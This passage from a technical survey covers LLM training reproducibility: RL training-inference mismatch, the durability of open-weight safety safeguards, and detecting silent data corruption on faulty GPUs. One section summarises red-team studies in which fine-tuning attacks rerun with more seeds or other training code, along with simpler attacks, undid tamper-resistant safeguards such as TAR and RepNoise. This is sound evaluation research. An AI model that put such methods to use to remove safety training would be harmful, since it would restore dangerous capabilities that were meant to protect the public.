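The weights become unstable for long answers because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If every token had a weight of 1.01, a 500-token answer would have a weight of about 145 and would dominate the batch. Real token weights partly cancel out, but researchers still usually cap large answer weights or discard the answers that have them. They can also weight each token separately, which is more stable but corrects less. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a token's weight corrects the choice of that token but not the probability of the text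 before it.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, instead recommend switching from bfloat16 to float16, which has steps eight times finer. Using float16 in both engines made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. Float16 covers a narrower range, so very small gradients can round to zero. Trainers prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large number and later dividing the gradients by the same number.

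They tested the corrections in two frameworks, VeRL and Oat, on 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. In bfloat16, GRPO without a correction peaked at 73% accuracy in VeRL and 84% in Oat, then collapsed. With capped token weights, it reached 82% and 88% before collapsing. Weighting whole answers and discarding those with large weights kept training stable but slow, and accuracy peaked at 95%. With float16, accuracy reached 99%, and the choice of method made almost no difference.

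These results also show that a baseline taken from another framework can be misleading. Token weights helped within each framework, but GRPO without them in Oat (84%) did better than GRPO with them in VeRL (82%). Qi, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between frameworks to the software that spreads training over several GPUs, though random seeds may also explain part of it. The researchers had to fix a bug in VeRL's version of the method before running the tests, so the gap could have been larger for someone who used VeRL without the fix.

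Float16 won't fix every mismatch. To save time, many systems let the inference engine continue with old weights for a while, so μ would differ from π even without rounding errors. Li, Zhou and Lan separated the two sources of mismatch in short runs on arithmetic puzzles, using Qwen models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The mismatch from rounding stayed roughly constant during training, but the mismatch from old weights grew because each biased update moved the trainer further from the inference engine, which made the next update more biased.

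The best correction depended on the source of the mismatch. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy after 40 steps, averaged over three runs. With no mismatch, the model reached 46.5%. Score centering subtracts the average of ∇ log π under the inference engine. This average was 0.1 in the earlier example.

| Correction | Engine with 8-bit weights | Engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
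| Importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

In the larger model, importance weights stopped working at step 11, when they had become so uneven that the effective sample size was less than half the actual number of samples. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore suggest copying the trainer's current model parameters to the inference engine whenever the effective sample size falls that low.

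Their way of measuring damage would also work for comparing frameworks. They divided the difference between a corrected run and a mismatch-free run by the typical difference between two mismatch-free runs. A value near 1 means the mismatch changed the model no more than chance did.

A safety paper that uses reinforcement learning should therefore name its training and inference engines, their precision, how often they share weights and which correction it used. Researchers should also test the trained model on the engine that will serve it. Qi, Liu and colleagues point out that importance weights adapt the model to the trainer's probabilities, while users get answers from the inference engine.

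### Safeguards that failed with other seeds and training code

Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights, which makes its safety training easy to undo. In 2024, researchers proposed several methods to make safeguards survive further fine-tuning. One was RepNoise, whose results were very unstable between seeds in the comparison with BECON. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced another, TAR, and called it the first method to withstand the paper's own rigorous tests. TAR was mainly used to remove weapons-related knowledge from a model and keep the model from relearning it. After tests with 28 simulated attacks, the paper claimed that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

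In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated parts of both evaluations on the released models. For RepNoise, they reproduced the published results using the original code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. The original code never shuffled the training data, so the simulated attack always ran the same way. They then turned on shuffling and ran each attack with five seeds. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, but in two of three settings the worst run made the protected model almost as harmful as one without the defence.

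TAR's results were similar. The protected model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, no better than guessing. According to the original paper, two of three attacks left the score at about 25% and the third raised it to about 45%. When each attack was run with five seeds, the highest score for each was above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

An average over seeds would understate this problem because someone trying to remove a safeguard can run the attack repeatedly and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success. The run in which the safeguard performs worst therefore matters most for a claim that it is durable, while the average is enough to show that one training method usually gives safer models.

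Qi, Wei and colleagues then replaced each paper's own training code with Hugging Face's standard trainer and kept the listed settings. The attacks generally became more consistent and more successful against both defences. In the RepNoise comparison, the two trainers also used different optimizers and slightly different loss masking, so the test can't show how much of the change came from the software itself. It does show that the published results depended on details that the listed settings left out.

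Small changes to the attack settings and the test prompt also weakened the apparent protection, although the prompt change no longer had this effect on a newer version of the TAR model. Qi, Wei and colleagues consider both methods useful early work that may still make attacks more expensive, but they object to broad claims of durability based on a narrow set of tests. The abstract of the published version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

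A newer approach, used in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), is to filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data, so that less of that knowledge can be recovered from the model. More recent defences can still fail under broader tests. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning to raise attack success rates on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

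### Varying the seed, framework and accelerator together

No published study appears to vary the seed, the framework and the accelerator together for safety fine-tuning. The closest ones vary one or two of them:

| Study | What it trained | Seeds | Frameworks | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | Chat models on ordinary instructions, tested for safety | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Alderete and colleagues | Classifiers of unsafe prompts | Up to 15 | 1 | 1 |
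| Qi, Wei and colleagues | Protected models under simulated attack | 5 | 2 | Not compared |
| Lyngkhoi and colleagues | Models for preferences and math | 1 | 2 | Not compared |

It is therefore unknown how much a change of accelerator adds to the spread between seeds, or whether some safety methods are more sensitive to it than others. If a new stack raises two methods' scores by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, but if it affects one method more, their order can change. With a standard deviation of 0.039, detecting a 0.05 change in the gap between the methods from one stack to another would take about 19 runs per method on each stack, or 76 in total.

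A smaller design can still test whether the conclusion holds beyond one GPU and one framework. The running example already needed about ten runs per method, and a group could do five on each of two stacks. If the spread is similar on both, this estimates the average gap as precisely as ten runs on one stack. However, it would reliably detect that the gap differs from one stack to the other only if the difference were large, around 0.10.

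The baseline and the new method must both run on both stacks. If each runs on a different stack, running more seeds cannot separate the method's effect from the stack's. Alderete and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning runs to machines by seed, so every method they compared at a given seed ran on the same machine.

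## How silent data corruption affects a training run

Silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong number without raising an error, can change the result of a training run. So can a different seed, framework or GPU, even when all the hardware works correctly. How much the corruption matters depends on how often it occurs and what it does to the finished model.

### Where the wrong values come from

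Most silent corruption in training seems to start with a physical defect in one chip. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress over the hardware's lifetime. Some of the servers in the study were healthy at first and began to fail their checks after use in training. Radiation can also flip a bit in a healthy chip, but this is comparatively rare at ground level.

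The most detailed field data come from ByteDance, where Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*). They could reproduce every confirmed incident on the same GPU, which suggests lasting defects rather than passing disturbances. One GPU with a memory fault passed all its tests after a restart, but the fault came back a month later.

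Lei and colleagues examined eight of the faulty machines more closely. Three had faults in matrix multiplication, three in the attention operation, one in normalization and one in memory. In one of the matrix multiplication faults, the wrong values appeared at regular intervals across the output, mostly in groups of four. A single execution unit produced all of them, and only when it used its matrix circuits. Its ordinary arithmetic circuits gave correct results for the same inputs.

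They found no incidents in the communication between GPUs, probably because several layers of checks protect data in transit. One alarm came from a software bug in which the training framework read invalid input and a kernel then wrote outside its own memory. A mismatch between two runs therefore doesn't prove that the hardware is faulty.

### Why error-correcting memory can miss them

Data-center GPUs have error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra check bits with each piece of data. When the GPU reads the data back, it tests whether the check bits still match the data. As Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) explain in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, the most common error-correcting codes can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but three or more can go undetected.

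A bigger limitation is that error-correcting memory protects data only after it is stored. If a faulty circuit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory stores 7 with the check bits for 7, and every later check passes. Seven of the eight faults that Lei and colleagues examined arose during computation, so these codes can't detect them.

The eighth case was a memory fault that error-correcting codes should have caught. A GPU saved a 32-bit number and later read it back with one bit changed. The error correction neither repaired the number nor reported the error, so Lei and colleagues suspect that the error correction itself had failed.

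### How one wrong value reaches every copy of the model

When several GPUs train a model together, each one often holds a full copy of the weights and processes a different part of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. With *N* GPUs, an error of size *e* in one GPU's gradient becomes an error of *e*/*N* in the average, but a huge error can still dominate the result. For example, if the correct gradient for some weight is 0.01 on each of eight GPUs but one GPU returns 1,000, the average is about 125 instead of 0.01.

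All eight copies apply the same wrong update, so their weights still match afterwards, and comparing them can't reveal this kind of fault.

Most training runs limit the damage with gradient clipping. The software computes the gradient's norm ‖*g*‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a limit *τ*, the software multiplies the whole gradient by *τ*/‖*g*‖. With a limit of 1, the wrong entry of 125 shrinks to about 1, but the correct entries also shrink to less than a hundredth of their size, so the clipped gradient consists almost entirely of the error.

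If the gradient norm overflows to infinity, the clipping multiplier becomes zero and the batch contributes nothing. The optimizer still moves the weights, using only its running average of earlier gradients. In a large run, one faulty GPU could therefore waste the work thousands of others did on that step. Altenbernd and colleagues derive this from the clipping formula, but their experiments used a single GPU, so they didn't test it in a distributed run.

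A corrupted calculation can also produce NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity. Any sum that includes NaN is NaN, so averaging across copies of the model spreads it to all of them, and training usually breaks down. This wastes computing time, but the researchers will notice the failure.

### Fifteen faulty servers

Ma and colleagues were the first to study in detail how real faulty hardware affects language model training. A cloud provider gave them temporary access to 15 servers that had failed its tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both at once. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy servers gave identical results, so any difference on a faulty server had to come from corruption, not rounding.

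The first experiment compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block, the two main components of every layer, with the correct values. After each comparison, the software replaced any wrong values with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. On the worst server, an average of 2.9% of the values leaving the attention blocks were wrong. On another, fewer than one in ten billion were wrong, and three servers made no errors in this test. The errors often came in bursts, and some wrong values were hundreds of times too large.

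In the second experiment, each server completed a whole training step before the comparison, and the faulty server then received the healthy one's weights. The norm of the gradient error never exceeded 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient, and on eight of the servers it stayed below 1%. So even frequent errors in single values had a fairly small effect on each update.

In the third experiment, errors built up over 2,500 steps of pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model. The loss was nearly identical on all the servers, but the weights on the faulty servers drifted away from those on the healthy ones. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights quickly began to diverge. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most servers, although some made errors far more often than others. This suggests that an error mainly starts the divergence and training then amplifies it, as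 it does with rounding differences.

### Fine-tuning on faulty hardware

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions, once on each faulty server and once on healthy hardware. To judge the size of the effect, they repeated the healthy run with a different seed for the order of the data. The table shows how many answers differed from those of the first healthy run, excluding two runs that failed completely.

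| Task | Accuracy on healthy hardware | Answers changed by a new seed | Most answers changed by a faulty server | Largest accuracy change on a faulty server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 1.1 points |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 56.8% | 42.2% | 2.8 points |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 14.6% | 21.5% | 4.1 points |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 18.7% | 17.4% | 3.3 points |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 0.7 points |
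| RACE | 87.5% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 0.7 points |

Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption changed no more answers than a new seed did. Apart from the two failed runs, this is true for five of the six tasks. On ScienceQA, however, corruption on six servers changed more answers than the new seed did. The comparison is rough because the researchers tried only one other seed, and another might have changed more or fewer answers.

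Of the 90 runs on faulty servers, 28 gave exactly the same answers as the healthy run, and 60 gave some different answers but had similar accuracy. The other two, on CosmosQA and RACE, scored 0%. Both ran on the same server, which produced normal models for the other four tasks. In its CosmosQA run, the loss jumped near the end of training, and accuracy fell from about 91% to zero. Two other servers had similar jumps in the middle of their CosmosQA runs, but those models had time to recover.

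These runs probably exaggerate the effect of one bad server in a large job, because here the faulty server did all the computing. However, the comparisons in the first two experiments may have hidden some errors, because they slowed the chips down and chips under less load make fewer errors. One server rarely made errors when the researchers checked every block, but made errors at every step when the researchers checked only once per step.

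### Injecting faults on purpose

Faulty servers are rare, and researchers can't choose where or when the errors occur. Some researchers therefore use fault injection, deliberately corrupting values on healthy hardware to test which errors do the most damage.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small Llama models from scratch in bfloat16. Only flips in the exponent, which sets a number's scale, had a measurable effect on the final loss. A flip in the significant digits changes a number by at most half its value, and a flip in the sign bit doesn't change its size, but a flip in the exponent can change it far more. Changing exponent bit *j* (numbered from 0 for the lowest to 7 for the highest) from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^*j*), and changing it from 1 to 0 divides by the same amount. For example, flipping the highest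 bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

The effect also depended on whether the flip happened in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, or in the backward pass. Errors from the backward pass go straight into the weight update, and faults there caused nearly all the measurable increases in final loss. They raised the gradient norm from its usual value of about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity. Forward faults also changed the weights, but the final loss mostly stayed within its normal range.

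More frequent faults did more harm. A 60-million-parameter model reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps, both without faults and with faults in one step out of 1,000. The loss rose to 4.33 with faults in one step out of 100, to 4.77 with one in ten, and to 7.38 with faults in every step. The model can apparently recover if it has enough fault-free steps between faults.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, compared faults in different parts of the model. They used two models with about 130 million parameters, and in 1% of the training steps they corrupted 100,000 values in one layer. In the forward pass, the effect depended on the part of the layer:

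- Faults in the values, the feed-forward block and the output of the layer raised the loss sharply, but most of this increase faded as training continued.
- Faults in the queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first, but they left the largest differences at the end of training.

Queries and keys determine how strongly each token draws on the others. The model turns their products into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so even an extremely large product produces weights that look normal. The layer then combines information from the wrong tokens, but its output has an ordinary size, so the error is hard to see even though it still influences later updates. In the backward pass, damage was similar in most parts of the layer and depended mainly on the size of the gradients, because small numbers have more zeros in their upper exponent bits and a bit flip is more likely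 to enlarge them.

Xia and colleagues found lasting damage from forward faults and Altenbernd and colleagues found almost none, but the results don't necessarily conflict. Xia and colleagues corrupted many more values. They also compared the damage with the differences between repeated runs from the same starting point, which were below 0.0005 in final loss, while Altenbernd and colleagues compared it with the spread between seeds, which was about 0.006. A difference that counts as lasting damage in the first study could therefore be too small to notice in the second.

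### What injection can't show

Fault injection can't show how often real faults occur. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their fault rates as stress tests, far above the rates in real training systems. Each injected fault set their models back by about 30 to 40 training steps, but they chose those faults for their large effect.

It's also unclear whether injected errors resemble real ones. Xia and colleagues modelled temporary disturbances in randomly chosen values, whereas all the incidents at ByteDance came from GPUs with lasting defects. Lei and colleagues rescaled the inputs to one faulty matrix multiplication and found that errors occurred only in certain ranges, a pattern that random bit flips wouldn't reproduce. For one input, the correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned almost zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

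Newer studies try to make the injected errors more realistic. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulates thousands of lasting and recurring faults during training in three number formats. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulates faults in the logic gates of a data-center GPU, because earlier software tools relied on hypothetical error patterns. Even with a very accurate simulation of a fault, researchers would still need field data on how common it is.

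### How often it happens

In 35 million GPU-hours, Lei and colleagues detected 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as a loss of NaN. In the other 15, training continued and the framework reported no error.

The faults appeared irregularly even on GPUs known to be bad. On one of them, the researchers trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings, and the loss differed in only one run. On other faulty GPUs, the time between incidents ranged from seconds to days. A single clean repeat on the same machine is therefore weak evidence that it is healthy.

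Dividing 35 million by 18 gives one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. The expected number of incidents in a job is its GPU-hours divided by that figure:

| Job | GPU-hours | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tune on 8 GPUs for a day | 192 | 0.0001 |
| Ten such fine-tunes for each of two methods | 3,840 | 0.002 |
| Pretraining on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days | 21.2 million | 11 |

The last row matches the scale of a real run, in which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. In 2024, Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of that training to silent corruption. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, these were 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions.

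Six and 11 are reasonably close, but Meta counted interruptions, whereas most of ByteDance's incidents didn't interrupt training until the detector found them. ByteDance's three visible failures alone would predict about two in a run of Meta's size. Ma and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models, or about four to eight in 54 days. Google used different chips and a run of a different size, so its estimate supports only the rough scale.

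The ByteDance rate is also uncertain. It is probably too low, because the detector checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications and missed a faulty GPU that other tests found. Incidents also fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, as the company removed bad GPUs. If both halves had the same number of GPU-hours, a run of Meta's size would have about 16 incidents at the first half's rate and about six at the second's.

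### Why the average rate can mislead

The calculation treats every GPU as equally likely to fail, but all 18 incidents came from 13 GPUs. The risk for a small group of GPUs therefore depends mostly on whether it includes a bad one.

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 GPUs, of which 13 are faulty. If someone picks eight at random, there is about a 1% chance of getting at least one of the 13. The other 99% of groups will have no incidents from these defects, however long they train. A group with a faulty GPU might have one every day. The expected number of incidents in a day's fine-tuning would then be about 0.01, or 100 times the figure in the table.

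The difference arises because ByteDance removed GPUs after detecting a fault, which kept its average low. A university group or a company that rents eight GPUs may have no such detector, so a faulty GPU may stay in use and affect one run after another. The ByteDance rate is therefore more useful for planning a large job on a well-monitored cluster than for judging a particular small machine.

Faults on one machine aren't independent, so a group that trains ten models on the same faulty server can't treat corruption in those runs as ten separate events.

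### What this means for a safety comparison

Silent corruption is an unlikely explanation for the gap in the running example. If each of the two models took a day to train on 8 GPUs, the expected number of incidents across both runs is about 0.0002 at the ByteDance rate, and 0.02 at 100 times that rate. By contrast, with the spread between seeds assumed earlier, two equally safe methods would differ by 5 points or more in about 36% of comparisons. Training with more seeds should therefore come before searching for faulty hardware.

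If corruption occurs, most of the evidence suggests that its effect will be similar to that of changing the random seed. It can still change a score noticeably. The largest accuracy change among the runs that didn't fail was 4.1 points, close to the 5-point gap in the example. The new seed changed accuracy on the same task by 3.7 points.

Running more seeds reduces error from silent data corruption only if the runs use different machines. As in a comparison across two stacks, the two methods being compared should run the same number of times on each machine. This also makes a bad machine easier to spot, because both methods' scores may be unusual there.

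A harmfulness test might rate a model that has failed completely as perfectly safe, because meaningless text doesn't fulfil a harmful request. The two failed models in Ma and colleagues' study had probably stopped giving usable answers, since they got every multiple-choice question wrong when guessing would have got some right. Asking a few ordinary capability questions, or reading some of the answers, would reveal the failure.

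Smaller changes in safety behaviour are harder to rule out. None of these studies measured refusals or harmfulness after real silent corruption. Ma and colleagues measured answers to multiple-choice questions, and the injection studies mainly measured loss. Loss is an average over many tokens, so it could stay almost the same while a model became more willing to answer a few dangerous requests. If refusal labels changed as often as the BoolQ answers did on the most affected server, 18 of 440 labels would differ, though probably not all in the same direction.

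Researchers could use Ma and colleagues' method to measure whether silent data corruption changes refusals more than an ordinary change of seed does. They would run the same safety fine-tuning on a faulty server and a healthy one, repeat it on healthy hardware with several other seeds, and give all the models the same harmful requests.

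## Detecting corrupted computations and recomputing them

A faulty GPU can change a training run while the loss looks normal, so engineers have to check for silent data corruption. They can test the hardware before training, monitor the run, check individual operations as they happen, or recompute part of the run. Most of these methods come from companies that pretrain models on thousands of GPUs, and several require changes to the kernels. A group that fine-tunes two models for a safety comparison can use simpler versions of some of these methods.

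### Testing the hardware before training

The cloud provider that lent its faulty servers to Ma and colleagues tests every server before customers use it. It stresses the chips' computing units and the communication between chips, then trains a small language model and compares the output with stored correct values. The computation is deterministic, so any difference points to a fault. The provider repeats the tests whenever a customer returns a server, but it can't run them while a customer is training, and a large job can last months.

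GPU makers also supply diagnostic programs, which take several hours per GPU. Lei and colleagues ran them on eight machines that had already corrupted training runs, and the programs detected only two. They cite an earlier figure from production, where such programs detected about 70% of faulty machines. The rate was probably lower for these eight because they had all passed strict stress tests before joining the cluster, which left the kind of faults that these tests tend to miss.

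Longer tests can find more faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that appeared only with certain number formats and took more than 8 hours of stress testing to trace. But no test can try every input, and some faults occur only when the numbers lie in a particular range. A GPU that passes is less likely to be faulty, but it may still corrupt a run.

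### Monitoring the loss and the gradients

Wan and colleagues present ByteRobust, the system that manages ByteDance's large training jobs. It raises an alarm if the loss or the gradient norm becomes NaN or rises to five times its previous level. This check adds almost no overhead, because training computes both numbers anyway.

Such alarms catch only the most extreme faults. The gradient errors that Ma and colleagues measured never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm, which is far too small to trigger an alarm with a fivefold threshold, and the loss in their pretraining runs looked normal.

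An alarm doesn't prove that the hardware is faulty either. In one month of ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced four incidents with NaN values, three to the hardware or system software and one to the users' own code.

ByteRobust therefore stops the job after such an alarm and runs the vendor's diagnostics and a network test. Every machine then runs one training step on a small reference model with fixed weights and input, and ByteRobust removes any machine whose output isn't identical to the correct result. If all the machines pass, it restarts the job in case the problem was temporary. If the failure returns, it undoes recent changes to the code.

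### A checksum for matrix products

Matrix multiplications account for most of the computing in training, and there is a cheap way to check them. Suppose a GPU multiplies two matrices A and B. Multiplying the result by a column of ones, written **1**, adds up each of its rows. In exact arithmetic,

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The right side gives the same row sums without computing the full product. It adds up the rows of B first and then multiplies A by that single column. For example, let the rows of A be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of B be (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of AB are then (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by this column gives

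- 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
- 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

Now suppose a faulty circuit returns 30 instead of 22. The first row of the product adds up to 49, while A(B**1**) still gives 41, so the first row contains an error. The same check on the columns should give 62 and 72, but the corrupted product gives 62 and 80, so the error is in the second column.

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the row check takes fewer than 70 million additions and multiplications. The check misses errors that cancel within a row, such as +8 and −8. It also misses an error in B that was there before the multiplication, because both sides of the equation use the same wrong matrix.

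### Why bfloat16 rounding hides real faults

On a GPU, the two sides of the equation round differently and rarely match exactly. The software needs a threshold to distinguish rounding errors from faults, and in bfloat16 this threshold has to be high. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can store only even numbers, so each entry in that range may be off by as much as 1. In a row of 4,096 such entries, the rounding errors partly cancel but typically leave the sum off by about 37. If a fault changed one entry from 300 to 320, the difference of 20 would be too small to distinguish from rounding error.

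Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty servers and found them unreliable. They used a standard threshold whose derivation assumes that the number of terms in each sum times the precision's relative rounding error is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, this product is about 0.0005 in float32 but 32 in bfloat16. They therefore ran the test in float32. The checksums raised frequent alarms on one faulty server and few or none on the others. In bfloat16, the checksums raised false alarms on healthy servers.

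Ma and colleagues suggest three reasons for the missed faults. The errors may have been too small to exceed the threshold, or they may have arisen outside the matrix multiplications. The checksums may also have made errors less frequent by reducing the load on the chips. They conclude that recomputation may be the best way to detect corruption reliably.

Lei and colleagues found a way to use checksums in bfloat16 training, with a detector called AEGIS. A GPU's matrix circuits multiply bfloat16 numbers but add the products in a float32 accumulator, and the kernel rounds the result to bfloat16 only at the end. AEGIS sums each row from the float32 values, before that rounding. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring float32 numbers are 65,536 times closer together than neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, so a change from 300 to 320 would be easy to detect.

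To compare the two approaches, they injected errors of different sizes during training on healthy hardware. The table shows the share of errors each kind of checksum detected. Error size is measured in multiples of the typical difference that rounding causes in a float32 checksum.

| Size of injected error | bfloat16 checksum | float32 checksum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
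| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers chose these sizes, so the table doesn't show what share of real faults the checksums would catch. Results in production were consistent with the table, however. Lei and colleagues never managed to locate an incident using bfloat16 checksums, and all their confirmed checksum detections used the float32 values.

AEGIS bases its threshold on the differences that each operation has recently produced, which change slowly during training, instead of calculating the largest possible rounding error. When a difference exceeds the threshold, AEGIS marks the operation as suspicious and temporarily raises the threshold, for example by doubling it. It lowers the threshold again after a period without alarms. This limits the number of alarms, but if a GPU makes frequent errors, its threshold could rise enough for AEGIS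 to miss some of them.

### Checking attention and repeated calculations

The attention weights form a matrix P, and softmax, the function that computes them, makes each row add up to 1. During the backward pass, training computes a gradient dV for the values that the tokens draw on, using the gradient dO of the operation's output:

dV = PᵀdO.

Here Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. AEGIS adds up each column of dV and each column of dO. These sums should match, because

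**1**ᵀdV = **1**ᵀPᵀdO = (P**1**)ᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO.

The last step holds because P**1** contains the row sums of P, which are all 1. Each row of the output gradient is divided among the tokens in shares that add up to 1, so the total stays the same. Suppose P has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and dO is the column (8, 2). Then dV is (7, 3), and both columns add up to 10. If a fault changes the 0.25 to 0.5, dV becomes (7, 5) and adds up to 12.

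This comparison also checks several earlier calculations. The backward pass recomputes P using a scaling value saved in the forward pass, so an error in either pass usually makes the rows add up to something other than 1. But if the queries or keys were wrong before the attention operation, softmax would still produce rows that add up to 1, and the check would pass.

AEGIS's other method uses calculations that training already does twice. To save memory, many frameworks discard intermediate results (activations) after the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. With deterministic kernels, both versions should have the same bits. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint using XOR, which sets each bit of the fingerprint to 1 if an odd number of the inputs have a 1 in that position. For example, the fingerprint of 0110 and 0101 is 0011. If 0101 becomes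 0111, the fingerprint changes to 0001.

XOR involves no rounding, so the fingerprint check needs no threshold. It also covers operations that have no simple checksum, such as normalization. AEGIS takes a fingerprint only after the last operation in a repeated chain, because an earlier error would normally change the final result. The check works only where training repeats the calculation, and it would miss a fault that produced the same wrong value both times.

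### How AEGIS confirms a fault

A high checksum difference could still come from rounding, so AEGIS computes the suspicious result again before reporting it. Saving whole matrices for this would take too much memory, so for most multiplications AEGIS keeps only the row of A with the largest difference and the matching row of the result. This is enough because B usually consists of model weights, which stay in memory. AEGIS repeats the calculation when the GPU is idle, which happens regularly in large jobs when one group of GPUs waits for data from another. If the repeated calculation gives different bits, AEGIS reports the device and the operation.

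Lei and colleagues tested AEGIS on the same eight machines as the vendor's diagnostics, running the training task ten times on each. AEGIS detected the faults in all eight machines, although no single check detected faults in every machine. On three of the machines, only one of its checks detected anything.

The 8 to 2 result probably exaggerates AEGIS's advantage. The machines had passed offline tests and then shown corruption during training, and AEGIS was the main tool for finding such machines. The selection therefore favoured faults that offline tests miss and AEGIS detects.

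In production, AEGIS computed checksums for only a sample of the operations, which kept the slowdown in training to 0.86%. Without sampling, the average slowdown was 1.61% with row checksums and 2.35% with both row and column checksums. If the 0.86% slowdown applies to all 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS used about 300,000 GPU-hours to find 18 incidents, or nearly 17,000 GPU-hours per incident. That may be reasonable when one fault can spoil the work of 10,000 GPUs, but a single fine-tune in the running example took only 192 GPU-hours.

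The one faulty GPU that AEGIS is known to have missed made its error outside the main layers of the model, where AEGIS had no checks. Lei and colleagues also occasionally repeated whole training tasks and found no further faults, but they can't rule out faults too rare to observe.

AEGIS has a separate warning system for differences too weak for a confirmed report. It compares GPUs that do the same operation on different parts of the batch and warns when one GPU's checksum difference is far above the rest, for instance by a factor of a million. It gave 21 warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from one GPU over a month, but offline tests couldn't reproduce a fault on it. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms. The paper doesn't explain the remaining one.

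### Recomputing the latest step

In April 2026, Altenbernd and colleagues proposed a detector that looks for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates instead of checking individual operations. When it finds one, it recomputes the step.

For each group of weights, the detector calculates the root mean square of the AdamW update, and it records the largest value, *R*. It then measures how much *R* has changed since the previous step, Δ*R*, and how much the gradient norm has risen, Δ*G*. It flags the step if

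Δ*R* > *μ*/(*α*√Δ*G*),

where *μ* is the average Δ*R* during the warm-up at the start of training and *α* sets the sensitivity. The researchers chose *α* = 0.05 after comparing values from 0.001 to 1. Higher values caught more faults but also caused more unnecessary recomputation.

With *α* = 0.05 and a rise of 1 in the gradient norm, the formula flags a step only if *R* changes by more than 20 times its usual amount. If the norm rises by 100, a change of twice the usual amount is enough. If the norm doesn't rise at all, the formula never flags the step, however much *R* changes. The detector also flags every step with an infinite or NaN gradient norm.

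The researchers trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters for 10,000 steps, injecting faults about once every 100 steps. The faults raised the smallest model's final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 and the largest model's from 3.26 to 3.34. With detection and recomputation, the losses returned to 3.50 and 3.26. In the researchers' own measurements, the detector slowed training by about 1% and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs.

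These tests favoured the method. They used one GPU and faults selected for their large effects, and the researchers switched off fault injection during each recomputation, so the second attempt always succeeded. A GPU with a lasting defect could make another error during recomputation. Faults that barely change the update would also go undetected.

### Protecting the most vulnerable calculations

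TrainSDC, which Xia and colleagues published in August 2026, combines three kinds of protection. Faults in the queries and keys are hard to notice later but can have lasting effects, so TrainSDC computes each twice and compares fingerprints of the two results. One fingerprint uses only the bits of each number, and another also includes the number's position, which makes two errors less likely to cancel out.

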